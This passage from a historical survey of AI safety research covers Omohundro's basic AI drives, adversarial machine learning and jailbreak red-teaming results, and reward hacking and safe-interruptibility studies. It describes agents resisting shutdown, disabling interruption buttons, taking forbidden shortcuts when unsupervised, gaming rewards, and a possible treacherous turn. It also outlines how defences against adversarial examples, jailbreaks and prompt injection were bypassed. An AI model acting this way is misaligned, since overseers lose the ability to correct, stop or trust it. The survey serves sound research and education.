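Yudkowsky's example involves a machine with a badly chosen goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that a harmless goal could be dangerous too. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a conference volume in 2008, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives. The argument runs as follows:

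1. An advanced system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It can foresee how events will affect its own future ability to act.
3. For almost any goal, it will achieve less if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it has extra computers, money or energy.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against resisting its owners or taking what belongs to others.
5. It will therefore tend to resist being switched off, guard its goal and gather resources.

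Omohundro defended the first premise with an argument from economics. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever and waste money on every trip. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to act as if it were maximising a single score.

To see how the later steps work, suppose a chess robot values each future game at 1 point and expects to play 1,000 more. If it lets its owner switch it off, it scores 0. If it resists with a 10% chance of success, it can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, so it resists. The designers could deduct 200 points for resisting, which lowers the expected score to −100, so the robot would allow the shutdown. But a more capable robot with a 50% chance of success would expect 500 − 200 = 300 points and would resist. Omohundro wrote that the drives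 would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and a fixed penalty may counteract them only while the robot has a low chance of resisting successfully.

In a March 2008 presentation, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that a capable system would treat any barrier to changing itself as a problem to solve. He also warned against telling the robot to maximise the number in its own record of games won, since it could increase the number without playing. This is reward hacking, and he proposed to prevent it by stating the goal in terms of real events. He offered no comparable design for a machine that would let people switch it off.

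The conclusion does not hold for every goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program searches among positions on a board, and that its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power lets the program look further ahead in the game, but its search never includes ways to avoid being unplugged.

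The objection is correct about chess programs, and it shows that the argument depends more on its second premise than Omohundro's example suggests. Whether the argument applies to a system depends on which actions the system can represent and take, which intelligence alone does not determine. An agent that can run code and send messages has far more actions available than a chess program. The laboratory models that disabled simulated oversight could take the relevant action, but their instructions were unusually strong, so they are poor evidence of what an agent would do under ordinary instructions.

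Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had expected people to start working on safe designs, but that some members of his early audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

### The AAAI panel

The field's main scientific society took up these concerns in 2008. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Etzioni but not Vinge, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

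Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman gave little argument for this confidence, noting only that progress had been steady and that AI scientists found its pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a fair reason to expect no sudden change soon, but it did not answer Omohundro's argument about how advanced systems would behave whenever they arrived.

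The panel nevertheless wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise surprises. Unlike testing, verification aims to cover every case. A system with 30 on-off inputs has about 1.07 billion input combinations, so a million tests cover less than 0.1% of them. A proof can cover them all, provided somebody can state precisely what the system must never do.

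The panel was less sceptical about misuse. Its members discussed how criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel shared a sense that defensive research should begin before one occurred. They named security, cryptography and intrusion detection as places to start.

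Horvitz and Selman reprinted their findings in 2012, still as an interim report, in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, partly because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed exaggerated. By then many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Selman now favoured building in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program to watch it. The panel also led to a longer project, which Horvitz outlined in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

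### What deployed systems used by 2009

Unlike in 1976, there were now AI systems to protect. Horvitz and Selman noted that organisations were deploying them at an increasing rate, some on quite a large scale. But Weld and Etzioni had not named any deployed system that used their constraints, and the panel's chairs still described formal controls resembling Asimov's laws as a subject of research. On this evidence, the constraints rate as absent from deployed systems in 2009, although a company could have built similar checks without publishing them. The other warnings of the period did not include a finished design that developers could adopt.

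Many computers already asked users whether they really wanted to delete all their files, which Weld and Etzioni regarded as a primitive way of stopping people from harming themselves. This prompt protected against the user's mistakes but not against a plan the program had made.

The other was formal proof, which chip makers used because they could not repair a faulty chip after selling it. As Yudkowsky described the process, an engineer chose the intermediate steps, a complex program produced the detailed proof, and a simple program checked every line. This worked for chips with 155 million transistors because engineers could specify exactly what a correct chip does, but nobody had a comparable specification for an agent that must avoid harming people.

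## Security researchers show that learning systems can be attacked, 2004 onwards

By 2009, when the AAAI panel called for defensive research, a few computer scientists had been studying attacks on learning systems for at least five years. Spammers were getting past email filters that learned from examples, so these researchers did not need to imagine a machine more intelligent than its makers.

### Spam filtering as a game

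A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The standard filter of 2004 learned from past emails to give positive scores to words common in spam and negative scores to words common in legitimate mail, and it blocked any email whose total passed a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that almost all such methods assumed the incoming data would not change in response to the filter. Spammers did change their emails, so people had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand.

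Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Every change to an email reduces what the spammer gains from delivering it, and the spammer gives up when no gain would be left. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails, and it missed all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

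The filter fails because it adds up the scores of an email's words. Suppose an email scores 6 points above the spam threshold, and the spammer adds 20 harmless words that each lower the score by 0.4 points. The score falls by 8 points to 2 below the threshold, so the filter lets the email through with its advertisement unchanged.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for this. For each incoming email, it calculated which spam emails a spammer would have changed into that text, and how likely those originals were. It missed 93 of the 481 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the simulated spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the new one missed 164.

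These results overstate the new filter's performance, because the simulated spammer was still trying to beat the old one. In a longer game, where both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The model also assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic, but they showed on real spam data that an attacker could still efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it.

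### Attacks on training data and on inputs

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the warning from spam to learning systems in general in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their example was an intrusion detector, which learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything else. They distinguished causative attacks, which tamper with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing, from exploratory attacks, which look for inputs that the trained system gets wrong.

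Researchers now usually call causative attacks data poisoning, the term used in the 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In the best-known case, which required no technical skill, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned abuse from its conversations with Twitter users and was posting it within 24 hours of its release (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, 2026).

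Barreno and colleagues also distinguished attacks that let an intruder through from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The second kind can remove protection without evading the detector, because staff may give up and switch it off.

Barreno and colleagues cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, in general, a learning system can keep its error rate below ε only if attackers control less than ε / (1 + ε) of its training examples. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. This is a worst case, but it means that a system that must be very accurate can tolerate very little bad data.

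Barreno and colleagues added a calculation of their own for a simple detector, which accepts anything within a fixed distance of the average of its past data and retrains on whatever it accepts. If the detector starts with N clean examples, an attacker who wants to drag that average a distance of D times the fixed distance must plant at least

N × (e^D − 1) examples.

With 1,000 clean examples, an attacker needs at least 1,718 planted examples to move the average by one such distance, and 19,086 to move it by three. A large stock of trusted data therefore makes this attack harder, though real detectors are more complicated than the one in the calculation.

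Barreno and colleagues proposed defences that included limiting how closely the system fits its training data, adding some randomness, and testing the trained system on a reserved set of known intrusions. An inspector could easily check for the reserved test set. The researchers called all these ideas speculative and acknowledged drawbacks. A system that relies less on its data is harder to poison but adapts less well to legitimate changes, and randomness adds ordinary mistakes.

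### Why tiny changes are enough

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers fail after changes too small for a person to notice, whereas spammers had to add whole words to get past filters. For every network and every image they tried, the researchers could produce a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. They called these images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, the changes made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label every picture an ostrich.

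Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero, so sensitivity to noise does not explain these errors.

Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different data. The rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. A second classifier used to check the first may therefore be fooled by the same images.

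Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only multiplication. Take a classifier that, like Samuel's checkers program, adds up weighted inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose someone changes every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by

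ε × m × n.

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the average weight size is 0.1 and each pixel changes by 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. That could easily change the answer, even though each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range. With 100 inputs, the same changes would move the score by 0.1.

Random noise has a much weaker effect because most of the changes cancel when each pixel moves up or down at random. With 10,000 weights of equal size, the score typically moves by about 0.1 instead of 10. Like the changes to the 10,000 pixels, the spammer's 20 words worked because their small effects all pushed the score in the same direction.

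The argument is a proof for a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that they behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to adversarial examples. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but are easy to disturb. If so, networks trained for the same task would probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, which would help explain why one altered image fools several of them.

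Researchers still do not agree on a full explanation for the weakness, but it does not seem to be limited to a few badly built networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it is typical of convolutional networks, a design widely used for images.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a defence: they generated adversarial examples during training and taught the network to classify them correctly. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more. The improved network was still overconfident when an altered image fooled it, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the wrong answer.

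Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this remedy, known as adversarial training, into a precise goal. Let θ stand for the network's settings, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and S is the set of changes that an attacker may make. Adversarial training looks for

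min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that causes the highest loss on one image. The rest is the developer's problem of choosing settings that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no change in S can fool the network on that image. In practice nobody can check every change, so Mądry and colleagues used a search that finds very damaging ones and gave experimental evidence that similar methods would not find much worse.

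Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With ordinary training, a network classified 95.2% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, and accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, accuracy under attack was 89.3%.

The method also needs far more computing power. For the photographs, the search took seven steps per image, so each round of training took roughly eight times the usual work. The network had to be large, because small networks trained against strong attacks gave the same answer to every image. The protection applies mainly to the changes in S, and an attacker can choose others.

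Mądry and colleagues called their results on photographs "still far from satisfactory" but concluded that secure networks were within reach. They published their code and invited others to attack two of their networks, which made the claim unusually easy to check.

### How published defences fared

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, and other researchers kept breaking them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises this history, beginning with an early study in which Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples.

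In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven made adversarial examples harder to find by the usual search but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. Under attack, four of the defended classifiers had an accuracy of 0%.

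Adversarial training was one of the two defences without this flaw. In the re-examination it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, which is good evidence that they had tested it honestly and thoroughly.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Almost no papers on defences included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Even so, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 of the recent defences they tested. They shared the results with the defences' designers, and all but one team replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Several defences that combined a new method with adversarial training were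 weaker than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. They also said that some of the techniques might still be useful. But all 13 papers had passed peer review, and the designers had usually tried to break their own defences. Designers have to rule out every attack, because a single successful one is enough to break a defence.

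Some researchers avoid this contest by proving that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the system's answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that these proofs usually cover only the smallest of the changes that people cannot see, and that they take a lot of computing. It also reports that adversarial training is still effective but scales poorly to large models, and that no defence yet works at scale, comes with a proof and resists attacks well in practice.

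### Language models, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers were repeating these re-examinations on language models. The usual attack on these models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse. Adversarial training is harder to apply to jailbreaks because someone writing to a chatbot can write anything. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier unnoticed must leave the picture looking the same, so a developer can define S, the set of changes the attacker can make.

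*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) likewise described defences that did well on fixed sets of prompts but failed once the attacker could adjust to them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reported a worst case in which attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity, succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. Those attackers could work directly on the model's internals, which users of a company's chatbot cannot do.

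Leading commercial models do much better, though not steadily. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked three models from the developer Anthropic:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% |

A minor update tripled the success rate, and the kind of attack affected it even more than the model did. In a campaign of 50,000 attempts that did not adapt to the model's replies, at most 0.2% succeeded, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the models nearly immune.

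Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It answered 56.1% of a matched set of hostile prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1. After the study corrected for how often each model answered, the rates were 9.7% and 12.1%, a much smaller relative gap.

Even at the lowest of these rates, 2.72% per attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 25 attempts if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9728²⁵ ≈ 0.50). Developers therefore need defence in depth. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines how independently the layers of defence fail. It re-tests published safeguards against attackers who know the defence they face, with one exception, and treats the layers together as a group of detectors whose shared weaknesses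 researchers can measure.

### What organisations did about it

While researchers argued over which defences worked, most organisations were not using any. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations that used machine learning. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security.

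Only 3 of the 28 organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems. Another 22 said they did not have the right tools, and 3 government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25, which seems to include those 3 bodies. 5 organisations had a working knowledge of the attacks, and 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples, which researchers had put so much effort into studying. One medium-sized financial technology company mentioned Tay. A security analyst said their organisation worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

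That analyst had a point, since an organisation with a limited budget could reasonably deal with phishing first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concedes that critics can call many of the attacks studied in laboratories artificial, and mentions an interview study that found only rudimentary attacks on AI in real use. Siva Kumar and colleagues also came across a belief that is harder to defend, that popular machine-learning software must already be secure because large companies had released it. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and some customers expected the provider to handle security.

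The sample was small, left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also over-represented security-conscious organisations, so the average organisation was probably doing even less.

Two larger British surveys are more recent. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, for which interviewers telephoned 350 businesses in early 2024. IFF Research (2025), which worked on the survey, published a summary of the results. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* covers British businesses in general, and its fieldwork ran from August to December 2025, according to DSIT.

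| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, published in 2020 | 28 organisations using machine learning | 3 of 25 secured their machine-learning systems |
| IFF Research, early 2024 | 350 UK businesses using or considering AI, in nine sectors | Nearly half had no security practices specific to AI |
| *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, late 2025 | The 31% of UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% had security measures for AI's risks |

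The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the table does not show whether protection rose or fell. The British figures also include businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. On this evidence, most of the organisations interviewed for the 2020 study had no protection against attacks on learning systems, and protection across British business was partial by late 2025. In both cases, many of the systems were already in use.

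The reasons differ from those in the Therac-25 case, where AECL declined to fit a sensor that engineers knew how to build. With adversarial examples, nobody could offer developers a complete fix, and the best partial one made classifiers less accurate and more expensive. Developers could still adopt other measures without solving the underlying mathematical problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for logs that would let staff trace an attack, a shared catalogue of known attacks, and red teaming, which Facebook had already begun.

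### Official guidance

British and American agencies issued joint guidelines for secure AI development in 2023, 17 years after Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure. In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre launched an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. According to *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security*, they also supported work on a global standard, EN 304 223, through the European standards body ETSI.

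There is little evidence that developers follow this guidance. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, a study commissioned by DSIT, describes what British companies that sell AI security services offer and how their services support the code, but it does not measure how many AI developers comply. The 24% in the breaches survey does not measure compliance either, because a business can have some security measures without meeting the code.

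Security training may matter as much as published guidance. In a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no statistically clear difference. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result fits the earlier interviews, in which developers often did not know how to protect the models they were building.

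## Research agendas for controllable AI, 2012 to 2017

Omohundro had worried about what a capable AI system might do even if nobody attacked it, but few AI researchers took up the question until machine learning began to improve quickly. In 2012 AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognising images, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that built game-playing systems. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, link this progress to a new round of warnings. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

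Bostrom called it a "treacherous turn" when an AI behaves well while people can still correct it, then changes its behaviour once they cannot. He also reviewed possible remedies, such as giving an AI goals of limited scope or having it learn what people value instead of relying on a programmer to write it down. None was a finished design, but within three years researchers had developed several of these ideas through mathematics and experiments.

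### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Thousands more signed later. The signatories included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, as well as Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

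The letter calls for research, so an inspector could not check compliance. An accompanying paper of the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is more specific and divides the technical work into four areas.

*Verification* means proving that a system meets its written requirements as long as its environment satisfies certain assumptions. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but a learning agent works in an environment that its designers only partly know.

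*Validity* concerns whether the requirements were right. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is required to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and picking it up again. A proof that the robot meets its requirement would not reveal the mistake, because the requirement should have been a clean floor.

*Security* covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and *control* covers people's ability to correct a system once it is running. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist having their goals changed or being switched off.

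The institute held its second conference at Asilomar in January 2017. CSER (2017) described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. It produced 23 principles, which are reproduced in a California resolution (LegiScan). They include avoiding strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, and planning for and mitigating AI's risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". These are commitments to take danger seriously, and don't specify any device or test that an engineer could build.

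### The sceptics and the replies

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing partly that nobody can usefully solve a problem before its form is known. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and signed the letter, doubted that a machine would resist being switched off unless someone had given it a drive to survive. A House of Lords committee, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, was also unconvinced, and in 2018 called the real opportunities and risks of AI "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

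Russell and colleagues replied that some research was justified even if the chance of very capable AI was low, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They rejected the label "anti-AI" and argued that researchers had a duty to make AI's effects beneficial.

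The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong, but so does Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The insurance argument is better, although it assumes that early research would reduce the damage, which Ng doubted. Researchers could give a more direct answer if they found the same problems in systems that already existed.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley agreed with critics that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five problems.

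| Problem | How the robot could fail |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a stray phone because people cannot check every item |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor |

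Weld and Etzioni's constraints would protect a vase from a robot only if a programmer had listed the vase. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty for changing the environment. Penalising every difference from the starting state would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving things. A better penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

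"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) traced reward hacking to several general causes. One is that a robot can usually observe only part of what its designer cares about. Another is that a measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system tries to maximise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more supplies when it cleans more, but if it were rewarded for using supplies, it might pour bleach down the drain.

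Amodei and colleagues proposed several defences that were specific enough for an inspector to check. A developer could cap the total reward, combine several measures of success, or use a sandbox to keep the agent away from the program that computes its reward. A developer could also plant "trip wires", weaknesses that an agent should leave alone, and stop the agent if it exploits one. They called these ideas preliminary and noted that a cap does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, that several measures of success can fail together, and that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire.

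### The boat race and the gridworlds

Six months later, OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded in 2015, reported a real example in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

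The targets were meant to encourage progress, but DeepMind (2020) explained that intermediate rewards can change which strategy is best. Such rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that moving away from the goal loses as many points as moving towards it gains. A boat that returned to its starting point would then gain nothing, whereas in the actual game each circle of the lagoon earned more points. The sceptic Andrew Ng had helped to solve this part of the problem in 1999, when he proved the underlying theorem with Stuart Russell and Daishi Harada.

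*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned such failures into repeatable tests, each on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent sees its reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. Stepping on and off one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track, but only progress around the track raises the hidden score. In another test, an agent that should water tomatoes can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. In a third, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present.

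The DeepMind team trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each test. Both earned high rewards but low hidden scores on these three tests and on a fourth about irreversible side effects. When the supervisor was absent, they took the forbidden shortcut. This looks like a small treacherous turn, but it required no deceit because the shortcut then carried no visible penalty.

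Leike and colleagues judged agents by a real score that the agents never saw. They defended the test as fair because designers do write faulty rewards, and they wanted agents to follow an objective's spirit rather than its letter. They expected the failures because neither program had any mechanism for avoiding them. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning offers no protection against a faulty reward, but it does not estimate how often real rewards are faulty.

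In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the tests with language models. They showed each model the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal, except in one extra run. On the boat race, they estimated the best possible hidden and visible scores at about 45 and 50.

| Model on the boat race | Hidden score | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
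| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |

In one run, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, and continued after noting this in its reasoning. Its visible reward was less than half that of the model that completed laps, so the loop looks as much like confusion as like successful cheating. The training results are stronger evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a locally rewarding habit, and settled into it before discovering anything better.

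### Agents that do not learn from interruptions

A learning agent may learn to avoid its off switch even if nobody has programmed it to preserve itself. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper from DeepMind and Oxford, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person must then shut the robot down and carry it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than it earns by sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

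Part of their solution is to make an interruption override the agent's choice of action, instead of appearing to the agent as an event in the world. The other part depends on how the agent learns. Many agents keep an estimate of how valuable each action is and adjust it after every step. Let r be the reward just received and γ the weight given to the future. Two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

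Q-learning: r + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken)

If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate and learns that the situation is bad. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available, so the interruption does not lower it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense. They fixed Sarsa by making its estimate use an action it would have chosen without the interruption.

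In another of their examples, an agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where an operator may interrupt it, or 0.9 on a route where nobody can. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the routes are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that takes them into account, so that agent will choose the route where the operator can't interrupt it.

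The guarantee applies only in the long run, and it requires the agent to keep exploring, so the stop button must sometimes fail at first. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works after t steps with probability 1 − c/log t, for a constant c between 0 and 1. After a million steps it would still fail about 7% of the time with c = 1, or 0.7% with c = 0.1. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to protect the button from accidental damage.

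The gridworlds included a test of this theory. A corridor square stopped the agent half the time, and a button off the direct path disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which descends from Q-learning, ignored it as the theory predicted, but only after a small change made it learn from the action that the interruption had forced. In the 2026 tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking also scored very well, but this was because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked into the square and concluded after the shutdown that the object "must have been picked up".

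### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted an agent with a positive reason to leave its switch alone. They answered LeCun's objection with Omohundro's argument, which Russell, a co-author, had condensed into the remark that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. To avoid this problem, they studied a robot that tries to produce what a person values but is unsure what that is.

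The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its expected results are:

- acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

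0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e,

which beats acting only if e is below 1/3. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% of the time |
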